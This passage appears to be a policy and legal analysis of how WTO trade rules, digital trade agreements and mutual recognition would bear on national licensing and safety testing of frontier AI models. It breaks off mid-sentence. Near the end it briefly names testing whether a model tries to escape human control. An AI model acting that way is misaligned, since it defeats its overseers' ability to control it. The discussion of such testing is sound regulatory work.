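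Documents that look like international standards for frontier AI may not count as such. In *Tuna II*, Mexico relied on the definition of "dolphin-safe" in an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body held that the organisation behind it was not an international standardising body, because new countries could join only by invitation. Such a body must be open to at least all WTO members. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the commitments companies made in Seoul came from a body that meets this condition.

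Under Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the aims named in the agreement and accords with a relevant international standard. The presumption can be rebutted, and a panel in the plain packaging dispute required a close match with the standard. A country that copies the EU's Code does not get this protection, because the Code is not an international standard. Importing countries that want to regulate frontier models therefore have a legal reason to get one written. Few of the countries that would benefit take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, where Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have had little representation.

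고 doubts that governments can agree on AI standards at all, because bias and privacy, unlike a numerical limit on electrical voltage, involve values on which countries differ. This disagreement seems less of a problem for the gravest risks of frontier models, since no government openly wants a chatbot to help build a biological weapon. The difficulty there is more likely to be technical, because evaluators keep changing their methods as models improve.

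### Testing before approval

Article 5 governs how a country checks that products meet its rules, through procedures such as testing, inspection and approval. The agreement calls this conformity assessment. The procedure must not be stricter than the importer needs to have "adequate confidence" in the product, given the risks if the product doesn't comply. 고 explains that the strictness needed rises with the danger. A medical device can justify stricter checks than a toy. But if a supplier's own declaration would give the same confidence as an outside test, requiring the test is an unnecessary obstacle.

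An exporting government would probably propose self-declaration for frontier models, which is close to the EU's approach. The importing country could cite the May 2026 incident that OpenAI, by the Commission's account, failed to report, and reasonably argue that a developer's word doesn't give it adequate confidence about a catastrophic risk.

Speed would be a bigger problem. The country must complete its assessments as quickly as possible, publish or communicate the normal processing time, and explain delays on request. It must not process foreign products in a less favourable order than domestic ones. Under the hypothetical rule, unlike under the EU AI Act, a model stays off the market until the laboratory has finished assessing it, so a country with five evaluators and several developers waiting could breach Article 5 through understaffing alone.

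Developers also update models after release. 고 considers this the deepest conflict between the AI Act and the TBT Agreement, which was written for products that stay the same after testing. The EU requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, but not for changes that the provider planned in advance and the first assessment covered. Regulators who apply this loosely may approve a system that later becomes unsafe, while those who demand a new assessment for every small update go beyond what adequate confidence requires. Article 5.2.7 suggests a compromise by limiting the new assessment to what the change makes necessary. The laboratory could repeat only the dangerous-capability tests after a significant round of further training on a frontier model, and run no new tests after a change in tone or price.

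How much a laboratory may see is also contested. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the outside body that certifies them obtain the trained model, including its parameters, if it needs them. Developers treat these as trade secrets. Article 5 of the TBT Agreement limits demands for information to what the regulator needs, and requires it to protect foreign companies' secrets in the same way as domestic ones. 고 argues that access to parameters could breach these limits, especially since governments have never agreed how much a regulator may demand. 고 adds that the parameters wouldn't explain why a system reached a particular decision. That objection is weaker for the hypothetical rule, because the laboratory only has to establish whether a model can do something dangerous, not why. The rule would be easiest to defend if the laboratory tested through an interface first and asked for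 more access only where those tests left a real doubt.

The security requirement would need inspections abroad, and some governments might not allow them. Article 5.1.1 requires equal access to assessment for suppliers "in a comparable situation". *Russia – Railway Equipment* (2020) began after Russia stopped certifying Ukrainian equipment and said that its inspectors could not safely travel to Ukraine. The Appellate Body held that whether situations are comparable depends on the facts of each case, including whether the regulator can check the product. By that reasoning, a country could approve an American developer whose data centre it had inspected and refuse a Chinese one that kept inspectors out. Refusing every Chinese developer without asking to inspect would be much harder to justify. However, if the security requirement falls outside the definition of a technical regulation, Article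 5 doesn't govern the inspections either.

The agreement encourages importers to accept equivalent tests from other countries, which would spare small regulators much of this work.

### What governments have said about the EU AI Act

WTO members must notify each other of a planned technical regulation or testing procedure if it may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard. They must do so while they can still change the draft, and they must take written comments into account. The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act in November 2021, describing it as covering AI whether or not it is part of a physical product. This suggests that the EU thought the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade might apply to standalone software. The evidence is weak, however, because the committee that oversees the agreement encourages governments to notify measures even when they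 are unsure of the effect on trade. The proposal also contained no duties for general-purpose models, because legislators added those duties later.

China responded in March 2022 by raising a specific trade concern, a formal complaint that members discuss in the committee without going to court. It said the definition of AI was too broad, and asked the EU to drop the requirement to give authorities access to source code. It also objected that no developer could make training data "free of errors and complete", as the draft required. In later meetings it questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that its definition drew on the OECD's, that authorities could ask for source code only with a reasoned request, and that the fines resembled those in its data protection law.

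The final Act requires high-risk systems' data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". This is close to what China wanted, but China can't be given sole credit because the draft wording also had critics in Europe. The Act kept access to source code, with conditions.

Soprana examined the Act's outright bans on certain AI systems and found potential for conflict with both the TBT Agreement and the WTO's agreement on services, but did not find that the EU has broken either. The bans are a poor guide to the frontier model rules because they keep a product out completely, while the duties on general-purpose models let in every compliant product. Soprana thinks trade law could also help governments write better AI rules, and the tests in Article 2 give this some support. A country that can explain why it chose its threshold, which alternatives it rejected and what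 its tests measure has probably written a better safety rule, regardless of how a panel would judge it.

Governments rarely take a trade concern as far as a formal dispute. By November 2024, WTO members had made 56,314 notifications under the agreement and raised 846 specific trade concerns, while the WTO counted 11 disputes. For digital products, there had been roughly 500 notifications and 50 concerns by June 2025. These digital product figures come from manually sorted search results and cover connected devices, drones and 5G equipment as well as AI.

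The committee has begun to discuss intangible products directly. In 2023, members considered how hard it is to regulate digital products whose properties change over time, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. AI was on the agenda again in 2025, in a session on critical and emerging technologies, Business and Maritime West Africa reported. The committee's minutes tend to record questions and prepared answers with little technical argument, and governments settle many concerns in private. A small importer that notifies a rule like the hypothetical one can therefore expect most of the pressure in bilateral talks, where the strength of its legal case may matter less than its other business with the exporting country.

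## What other trade rules apply when a model is supplied as an online service?

Hosted models, which make up most of the commercial market, fall mainly under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATS leaves importing countries more freedom than the rules on goods, because its strictest duties apply only where a country has promised to open its market. But many countries made such promises for computer services in the 1990s, before frontier models existed.

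The EU would struggle to argue that hosted models fall outside this agreement. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) reports that the EU has sided with the governments that apply the services rules even to digital content that companies also sell in physical form. The AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products, so the EU may have to defend it under both the goods and the services rules.

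### What each country has promised

The GATS distinguishes four ways of supplying a service, two of which matter here. In cross-border supply, the supplier and the customer stay in their own countries, as when a foreign developer answers requests through an API. With a commercial presence, the supplier opens a subsidiary or branch in the customer's country.

Each WTO member has a schedule listing the service sectors it has opened and the limits it keeps on each form of supply. The duties on market access and national treatment apply only to listed sectors. A country that left out computer services can ban a hosted model without breaching either duty, provided no other entry in its schedule covers the model. The duty to treat all trading partners alike applies to nearly every service, listed or not.

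The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) lists 141 schedules, counting the EU's as one. Of these, 84 contain commitments on computer services, including 53 that cover the whole sector. The remaining 57, about two in five, contain none. About two-thirds of the commitments in the various branches of computer services put no sector-specific limit on cross-border supply, so a large group of countries has little room to shut out a foreign supplier.

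A chatbot may not count as a computer service. Many countries wrote their schedules using a United Nations product list from 1991, which has categories for data processing and databases but none for AI. The WTO Secretariat considers AI "at its core, a computer service". Yet a model that examines a photograph of a mole might be supplying medical diagnosis, and one that teaches algebra might be supplying education. Countries have promised much less in most other sectors than in computer services.

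A frontier model can provide many kinds of service under one account. A rule on diagnostic apps would probably concern medical services, but a rule on the underlying model, which customers buy for any purpose, fits computer services better. A country that has made no commitments on health services may therefore not be able to rely on that to defend a rule on the model. Soprana's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis on AI and the GATS, finds it unclear how far AI services are new or versions of existing ones, so it is hard to tell whether a country's commitments cover them. Commitments also differ within the EU. Italy has fully opened cross-border secondary education and Finland has made no commitment on it, so the same EU rule on AI that assesses pupils could put Italy in breach but not Finland.

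WTO judges have been unsympathetic to the argument that an importing country cannot have promised in 1995 to admit something that did not exist then. The panel in *US – Gambling* held that cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the country's schedule says otherwise. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body read China's promise on distributing sound recordings as covering online distribution.

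Soprana reports that a minority of scholars now question this approach for technologies that transform the economy, because it can stretch promises far beyond what governments intended. Article XXI also allows a country to withdraw a promise from its schedule once it has been in force for three years, if the country negotiates compensation with the affected trading partners. The procedure is slow, but a government that plans to license frontier models for decades might prefer it to defending every licence refusal.

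### When a ban counts as a quota

Under Article XVI, a country that has promised market access may not limit the number of suppliers or the quantity of service they provide. In *US – Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American law stopped its companies from taking bets over the internet. The United States replied that it had never meant to open gambling to foreigners, but its schedule listed "other recreational services (except sporting)". In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that this included gambling. It also ruled that a complete ban on remote supply counted as a limit of zero, or "zero quota", even though the law mentioned no number.

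Suppose a country with a full promise on computer services adopts the hypothetical rule from the discussion of product standards, which keeps out large models until they pass a biological weapons test and their developers secure the weights. Sekine thinks the EU could breach Article XVI by shutting AI services out of its market if its schedule doesn't mention the restriction. But the hypothetical rule probably isn't a quota, because it admits any number of developers that meet its conditions, and the *Gambling* panel distinguished limits on quantity from standards of quality.

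That changes if no model can pass. A country that requires a certificate before it has approved any laboratory to do the testing has in effect banned frontier models. If every leading model failed the weapons test, an exporting government would argue that this rule was also a ban, although the importing country could answer that the models were at fault, not the rule.

A condition is harder to defend if foreign companies cannot meet it because they are foreign. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the EU's digital rules, argues that the sovereignty requirements in the EU's draft cloud certification scheme amount to "zero quotas for foreign suppliers". The argument has some force against a rule that a supplier must have its headquarters in Europe, but much less against a safety test that an American company can pass.

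### Standards for the service and its supplier

Rules on quality fall under Article VI, on domestic regulation. The article doesn't define a "technical standard", but Sekine quotes a definition negotiators have used, which covers measures that set "the characteristics of a service or the manner in which it is supplied". This is wider than the definition of a product rule. It is doubtful that a developer's security counts as a product characteristic, but it seems to be part of how the developer supplies the service. Services regulators routinely look at the supplier, since a customer can't judge an accountant's competence or a bank's reserves from the service alone.

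In sectors where a country has made commitments, Article VI of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires it to administer its rules reasonably and impartially and to decide on applications within a reasonable time. Its standards must not undermine those commitments by being vague or more burdensome than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service". Article VI makes an exception for standards that trading partners could have expected when the country made its commitments, but this would not cover testing AI models for biological weapons risks if the commitments date from 1995, because nobody expected such tests then.

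The words about quality could cause trouble for a safety regulator, because an exporter could argue that the security requirement has nothing to do with the quality of a model's answers. The importer could reply that a service that endangers the public is a poor-quality service. WTO case law gives little guidance, and governments never completed the fuller rules that the article called for. Soprana thinks this leaves some room for national AI standards, but worries that a strict necessity test could remove it.

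Seventy-two governments, which account for 92.5 percent of world services trade, have accepted further commitments that took effect in February 2024. They agreed to publish draft licensing rules and technical standards in advance and to consider comments from interested persons. This is a modest burden for a country writing AI rules, and it gives foreign developers a formal chance to object before the rules take effect.

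### Equal treatment of services

The national treatment rule in Article XVII requires a country to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than like domestic ones in the sectors it has opened. Soprana points out that judges would struggle to decide whether an AI service and a human one are "like". If they aren't, a government may favour the human one, for example by subjecting AI tutors to rules that human tutors don't face. This doesn't help a government defend the computing threshold, which distinguishes between AI models, not between AI and human services.

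The threshold is more open to challenge here than under the rules on products, where a legitimate regulatory distinction can excuse a disadvantage to imports. In *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), the Appellate Body declined to read a similar allowance into the GATS. A government that treats like services unequally must justify this under the exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof.

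The duty in Article II to treat trading partners alike applies whether or not a country has promised market access. A country that has made no such promise would therefore still risk a breach if it let American developers take the laboratory test but rejected Chinese developers without testing them.

### The exceptions for health, morals and safety

A country can defend a breach under Article XIV if its measure is necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce certain laws, including laws on privacy and safety. The country must also show that it doesn't apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises protectionism. In *Gambling*, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States' laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States lost on the second condition because a federal law on horse racing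 appeared to let American companies take bets remotely.

According to Soprana, no government that relied on this article had satisfied the second condition by 2022, and governments may find it difficult to use the exception for rules on AI. The difficulty usually comes from how a government treats different suppliers, and a government can control that treatment. A country that applied its weapons test to every capable model, including those of local companies, would avoid the American mistake. It should also accept protections that differ from its own if they work as well. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), a case under the similar exceptions for goods, the Appellate Body objected to how rigidly the United States expected other countries to copy its programme for protecting sea turtles.

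Legal writers have studied the EU AI Act's bans more closely than its duties on frontier models. Fang's *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules* finds that the bans may conflict with GATS but that the EU could escape liability in some circumstances. Soprana expected the EU to defend its high-risk rules as protecting health or as enforcing safety laws. A frontier model test has a stronger claim on health grounds than most of these rules because it aims to prevent mass deaths. The claim is weaker if a single small country imposes the test, since, as with product rules, its test may do little to prevent those deaths.

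### Whether catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national security

Article XIV *bis* allows a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to supplying the military or to nuclear materials, or the country takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers actions that carry out a country's duties under the UN Charter to maintain international peace.

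No WTO panel had interpreted this article by the time of Soprana's thesis, so lawyers rely on a case about the almost identically worded rule for goods, *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian road and rail cargo from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia argued that only it could judge its own security. The panel held instead that judges decide objectively whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes aren't enough. Once an emergency exists, the government may largely decide for itself what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure plausibly serves that purpose. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the description.

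Soprana doubts that a race for AI leadership would count as an emergency. The risk that a private user might build a pathogen with a chatbot's help seems even less likely to count, because it has little to do with relations between states. The security requirement is easier to justify as a response to an emergency, since the thief may be a foreign government, but espionage is a permanent threat and an emergency is presumably temporary. An actual attack, or the theft of a model's weights during a military confrontation, could qualify.

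The other grounds are narrower but may be more useful. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear bomb is connected to nuclear materials. Biological weapons aren't on the list, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An importing country could argue that its test helps carry out this duty. This is probably the best security argument for a biological weapons test, although the resolution predates modern AI and a judge might find that controlling a general-purpose chatbot goes well beyond it.

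The United States, the most likely complainant, would also find it awkward to ask a panel to review another country's security claim. It has long maintained that a government alone judges its essential security, and in 2022 it rejected panel rulings that found no emergency to justify its steel tariffs.

### Source code and access for evaluators

Many newer trade agreements include digital trade rules, among them a ban on requiring source code as a condition of market access. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, counts this ban among the commitments that increase access to AI, and notes that exceptions allow governments to pursue other aims such as consumer protection. Source code bans affect regulators more than AI-specific provisions do. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found AI-specific provisions in only five agreements. These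 provisions are 150 to 350 words long and mostly encourage governments to cooperate and adopt ethical frameworks.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has since joined, bars members from requiring "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government may still require a company to change its code to comply with the law.

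The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) protects source code whether or not the software is mass-market, and also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". But it lets a regulator obtain the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, if the regulator guards against unauthorised disclosure. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and Britain bans government demands for source code more broadly, whether or not they are a condition of sale. It makes an exception for regulators that protect the public safety of users online, and confirms that the general and security exceptions can cover a certification procedure.

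None of the three mentions model weights. Programmers write source code, whereas weights are numbers produced by training, so the ordinary meaning of "source code" doesn't include them. A developer might have a better argument under USMCA, which defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" towards a result, because the weights largely determine how a model gets from a question to an answer. But the clause protects only algorithms that appear in source code, and weights are stored separately. No tribunal seems to have ruled on this.

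Under the hypothetical rule, a laboratory that tests a model through an API needs no source code, so the clauses don't affect it. A laboratory that runs the weights on its own computers may need the developer's software, which is source code. Inspectors who check a developer's security might also want to read the programs that control access to the weights. USMCA would allow this in a specific inspection, but a standing demand for the code of every new model is harder to describe as specific.

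These clauses protect only companies from countries that have signed the relevant agreement. The United States withdrew from the Pacific pact before it took effect, so an American developer can't benefit from the CPTPP clause unless, perhaps, a subsidiary in a member country owns the software. American developers are protected in Mexico and Canada, and in Japan under a separate 2019 digital agreement. The clauses don't stop a country that has made no such promise to the United States from demanding an American developer's code. A wider ban looks unlikely for now, because the WTO's e-commerce talks covered source code but negotiators left it out of the 2024 text. IDOS's *After Yaoundé*, written after the WTO's March 2026 ministerial conference, reports that the signatories plan to apply that agreement provisionally outside the WTO's formal framework.

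USMCA and the CPTPP also have wider security exceptions than the GATS. They let a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, without limiting those measures to listed circumstances. A country could invoke them for catastrophic AI risk without first proving an emergency.

### What a breach costs

A country that loses a WTO dispute gets time to change its rule. If it doesn't, the winner may ask the WTO for permission to raise tariffs or suspend other trade obligations, up to roughly the value of the trade it is losing. The ruling doesn't strike down the law or compensate companies for past losses.

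Antigua gained little from its victory. It asked for the right to retaliate by more than $3 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators allowed only $21 million. The United States never opened its market to Antigua's betting companies. Instead, it began withdrawing its commitment on gambling and negotiated compensation with the EU and others. A small importer might face more retaliation than the United States did. If it banned the illustrative developer with €50 billion in revenue, and accounted for 1 percent of the developer's sales, the United States could claim the right to retaliate by up to about €500 million a year. Tariffs on that scale would hurt a country that exports mainly coffee or clothing.

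The United States would now struggle to get that far. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, saying that the judges invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

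Panels still hear cases, and IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that they continue to treat the Appellate Body's decisions as authoritative, so *Gambling* remains a good guide to how a panel would rule. But a country that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and so stop the ruling from taking effect. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that the United States did this after a panel ruled on its clean energy tax credits. An importer that lost a GATS case to the United States could do the same.

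Around 60 members have closed this loophole among themselves through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which sends appeals to arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. In a 2026 statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participants' ministers promise dispute settlement "without 'appeals into the void'". China and the EU take part, but the United States does not. A participating country that excluded a Chinese model without testing it could therefore face a binding ruling, but if the United States won a similar case, the country could block enforcement by appealing. The legal risk is greatest when an importer treats Chinese developers worse than American ones, and some governments may be most tempted to discriminate in this way.

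This imbalance may last. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025) predicts that the Appellate Body will stay out of action for years. In April 2026, Third World Network reported that the United States doubted that even a reformed system would work and hinted that it would rather settle disputes bilaterally. The United States already charges extra duties on Brazilian goods after investigations under its own trade law, while Brazil is asking for a WTO panel. A small importer probably has more reason to worry about US action outside the WTO than about losing a GATS case.

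## Can importers rely on safety tests done abroad or certify models jointly?

Few importing countries could staff a laboratory that tests frontier models. Those that could would mostly repeat one another's work, because a developer usually sells the same weights in every market. Governments faced this problem long ago with radios, medicines and aircraft, and many adopted mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's checks. Some of these agreements have saved companies years of repeated testing, but others never worked, usually because one government didn't trust the other's inspectors.

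### Accepting tests and accepting rules

An importer can recognise foreign tests while keeping its own rules. For example, a Canadian laboratory may test a radio against European limits and issue a certificate that the EU accepts. An importer can go further and treat foreign rules as equivalent to its own. Since 1998, most goods that are legal to sell in either Australia or New Zealand have been legal to sell in the other, even where the two countries' product rules differ.

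The TBT Agreement encourages both. Under Article 6.1, WTO members must accept the results of foreign testing "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that it gives as much assurance as their own, and Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate agreements to recognise each other's results. Article 2.7 asks them to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations that achieve the same aims by other means. Hosted models mostly fall under the services rules, where Article VII of the GATS lets a country recognise another's licences and certificates. It must then give other members a chance to show that theirs deserve the same recognition, so an importer that accepted American test results would have to give China that chance.

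Exporters can use these articles too. Suppose an American government body has already tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the capability that the hypothetical rule covers. The American government could ask why the importing country insists on testing the model again, and that country would need a reason to think the American test less reliable.

Recognizing foreign tests works better for some safety properties than others. A single good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is enough for every country that buys the same weights. Recognition helps less with output properties, because countries want different things from a chatbot in different languages and can test most of these properties cheaply at home. Checking developer practices requires an inspector at the company's premises, and the developer's own government can send one far more easily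 than a foreign government.

A country without frontier developers can recognize foreign safety tests even though it has no tests to offer in return. Since 2024 Britain has offered a faster route for medicines that the American, EU or certain other regulators have already approved. A small importer of AI could likewise admit any model that is lawfully on sale in the EU. This would cost almost nothing but give little assurance of safety. A model's presence on the EU market shows only that it hasn't been withdrawn, because models, unlike medicines, don't have to pass a review before they are sold there.

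### What became of earlier agreements

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. It let laboratories on each side test telecoms equipment against the other side's rules, and this worked, but the parts on electrical safety, medical devices and medicine factories did not. American law required independent laboratories to certify much of the electrical equipment in workplaces, while most European manufacturers could declare compliance themselves. The American workplace safety agency insisted on vetting each European laboratory, and the EU eventually suspended its obligations under the electrical safety part.

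For medicines, a 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to judge whether European factory inspectors were as good as its own, but the FDA didn't finish. Work resumed only after Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 and FDA staff had watched European auditors at work. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight EU countries, and the FDA accepted the last EU country in July 2019. European importers then no longer had to retest each batch of medicine from the United States. Both sides had used similar manufacturing standards for years, so the obstacle was lack of confidence in the inspectors more than disagreement about the rules.

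The EU's experience with American data protection shows that recognizing another country's rules as equivalent can be a fragile arrangement. The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there freely. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and Europeans had little redress. Thousands of companies had relied on each decision. A third, from 2023, survived its first court challenge in 2025. An importer that relied on American oversight of AI would similarly risk the US government changing the terms, even if the AI companies themselves behaved well.

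Relying on foreign aircraft certification worked for years and then failed badly. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts much of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s work on American aircraft. EASA accepted the Boeing 737 MAX on this basis in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after faulty sensor readings led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

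China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, and extended its review to safety-critical systems beyond the faulty software. It flew its own tests in September 2020 and let the plane return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some conditions of its own, such as allowing pilots to silence a false stall warning. Dozens of countries grounded the plane within days, but few had the engineers to decide independently when it was safe again.

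### A shared test

These cases suggest that before an importer relied on a foreign test of a frontier model, the two governments would need to measure the same thing, the importer would need to trust the testers, and the testers would need access to the model. Whoever learned of a failure would also need to tell the others, and the importer would need to be free to stop relying on the tests.

The United States now examines some of its own frontier models before release, but foreigners cannot read the standard it uses. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government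 access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments.

The administration finalised the framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. The review concerns cyber capabilities, so an importer would learn nothing from it about pathogen risks and would not learn the result on hacking.

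The order calls the framework voluntary, but developers may not feel free to decline. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials had agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name. The law firm HSF Kramer takes a similar but milder view, that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. If they are right, importers can infer from a general release that the American government did not object. That gives them some information, but a government that checks for threats to American networks may care less about threats to Kenyan ones.

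Government evaluators have done more of the groundwork for recognition through their international network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in November 2024. In a first joint exercise, several members tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Testing laboratories in other industries routinely run comparisons like this before they trust one another's figures. Without them, two countries might mistake a difference in testing method for a disagreement about a model.

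The network cannot require tests or issue certificates, and its members have not agreed how much capability is too much. Countries can still recognize each other's tests without that agreement. If a British laboratory reports how much a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure, Canada and Japan can each apply their own limit to the result. Treating each other's rules as equivalent is more demanding, because governments would also have to agree on the limit. Both approaches also face the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities reliably.

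### Trusted testers and access to the model

The NSA would be an awkward tester for other countries to rely on, because its work includes breaking into foreign networks and it might not disclose a hacking capability it found useful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the US Commerce Department, looks more suitable. It evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that warns against a mandatory approval system, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 and many other leading developers have followed.

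Political pressure could weaken confidence in any American tester. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, points out that the president could use secret criteria to hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but foreign regulators could not tell if it did. The 737 MAX case showed how long a regulator's closeness to a company can stay hidden from the governments that rely on it.

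The usual remedy is to check the testers, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of doing so. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify that wood comes from well-managed forests, and a single accreditation body audits all of them. In electrical engineering, the International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat a test that a member has already done. Government evaluators of AI could adopt peer review quite easily, since they already run joint exercises. A ban on repeat testing would be premature while testing methods still change with every generation of models.

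The EU AI Act provides for foreign testing of high-risk AI systems, but not of frontier models. Under Article 39, a body established in a non-EU country can do the work of an EU-approved assessor if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. General-purpose models need no official assessment, so a foreign laboratory has no certificate to issue.

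The absence of a test also removes the usual reason for an agreement. In 1998, companies on both sides of the Atlantic wanted recognition because it would spare them duplicate testing. American developers have little to gain from EU recognition of American tests, because the EU doesn't require them to pass a test of its own. The main exception is the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice requires in some cases. A signatory might be able to count a government institute's tests towards that evaluation. An importer that first imposed its own test could offer to recognize foreign tests in exchange for concessions.

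Safety testers abroad have more trouble getting access to models than testing them competently, as Britain found in the autumn of 2026. Its AI Security Institute is probably the tester that other importers would most like to rely on. In late 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its American counterpart. In September 2026 the White House asked both companies to withhold their new models from the institute. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given, "Because they're American companies". Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,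 reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration reversed its request within about three weeks. Accounts differ on whether Washington had wanted to stop the British tests or only to go first. Even going first would matter, because if the American review takes the full 30 days, a foreign laboratory may get the model only shortly before customers do.

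European medicines inspectors have a legal power to enter factories, whereas the British institute tests models at the developer's invitation. With a market access condition, Britain could refuse to admit a new model until the institute had tested it, and the developer would have to weigh the British market against the wishes of its own government. This would be better for Britain than depending on goodwill, though a developer as exposed to pressure from Washington as Anthropic might well give up the market for a while.

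Access to developers' practices is even scarcer. The FDA inspects American medicine factories because US law requires it, and the EU accepts the results. No US federal law provides for inspections of how frontier developers protect their model weights, so foreign governments have no results to accept. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies write these themselves, so they don't replace inspection results.

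### Incidents and the right to stop

Regulators that recognise each other's medicine inspections also share an alert system, so one that learns of a contaminated batch warns the others. The arrangements for frontier AI are much weaker. Even a legal duty to report incidents may fail, as the Commission says it did with OpenAI's incident of May 2026. A country without such a duty will probably hear of an incident only through the press or if the developer chooses to mention it. A government that relied on another's test would then keep relying on it after the test had proved wrong.

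Importers already meet only one of these requirements, the right to suspend. The EU can request a withdrawal, Malaysia has shown that it can block a service within days, and nothing in WTO law prevents a country from ending its reliance on tests it no longer trusts, as long as it treats suppliers alike. As with the 737 MAX, the difficulty is deciding when to let the model back. A country without evaluators can base that decision only on assurances from the people whose earlier judgment was wrong.

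Importers could share the work of testing models. The medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain divide up the review of a new drug. Each examines part of the file, then decides for itself whether to approve the drug. For AI, one institute could test whether a model helps users build biological weapons, another whether it helps with hacking, and a third whether it tries to escape human control. Each country would rely on the others' test results but make its own decision, and would keep enough expertise to notice a bad result.

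Members of such a group would have little reason to leave over the testing itself, since a member that left would have to do all of it alone or none of it. But when deciding whether to approve a model, a government might be tempted to read an ambiguous result generously because it wants the model quickly or hopes to attract the developer's next office.

### Certifying countries instead of models

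Trager and colleagues propose certifying governments. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and audit whether each member's regulator enforces them on its companies. The organisation would not normally inspect developers, which should reassure governments worried about their companies' secrets. It could, however, monitor companies for countries that lack the staff. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

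The proposal borrows from organisations that already work this way:

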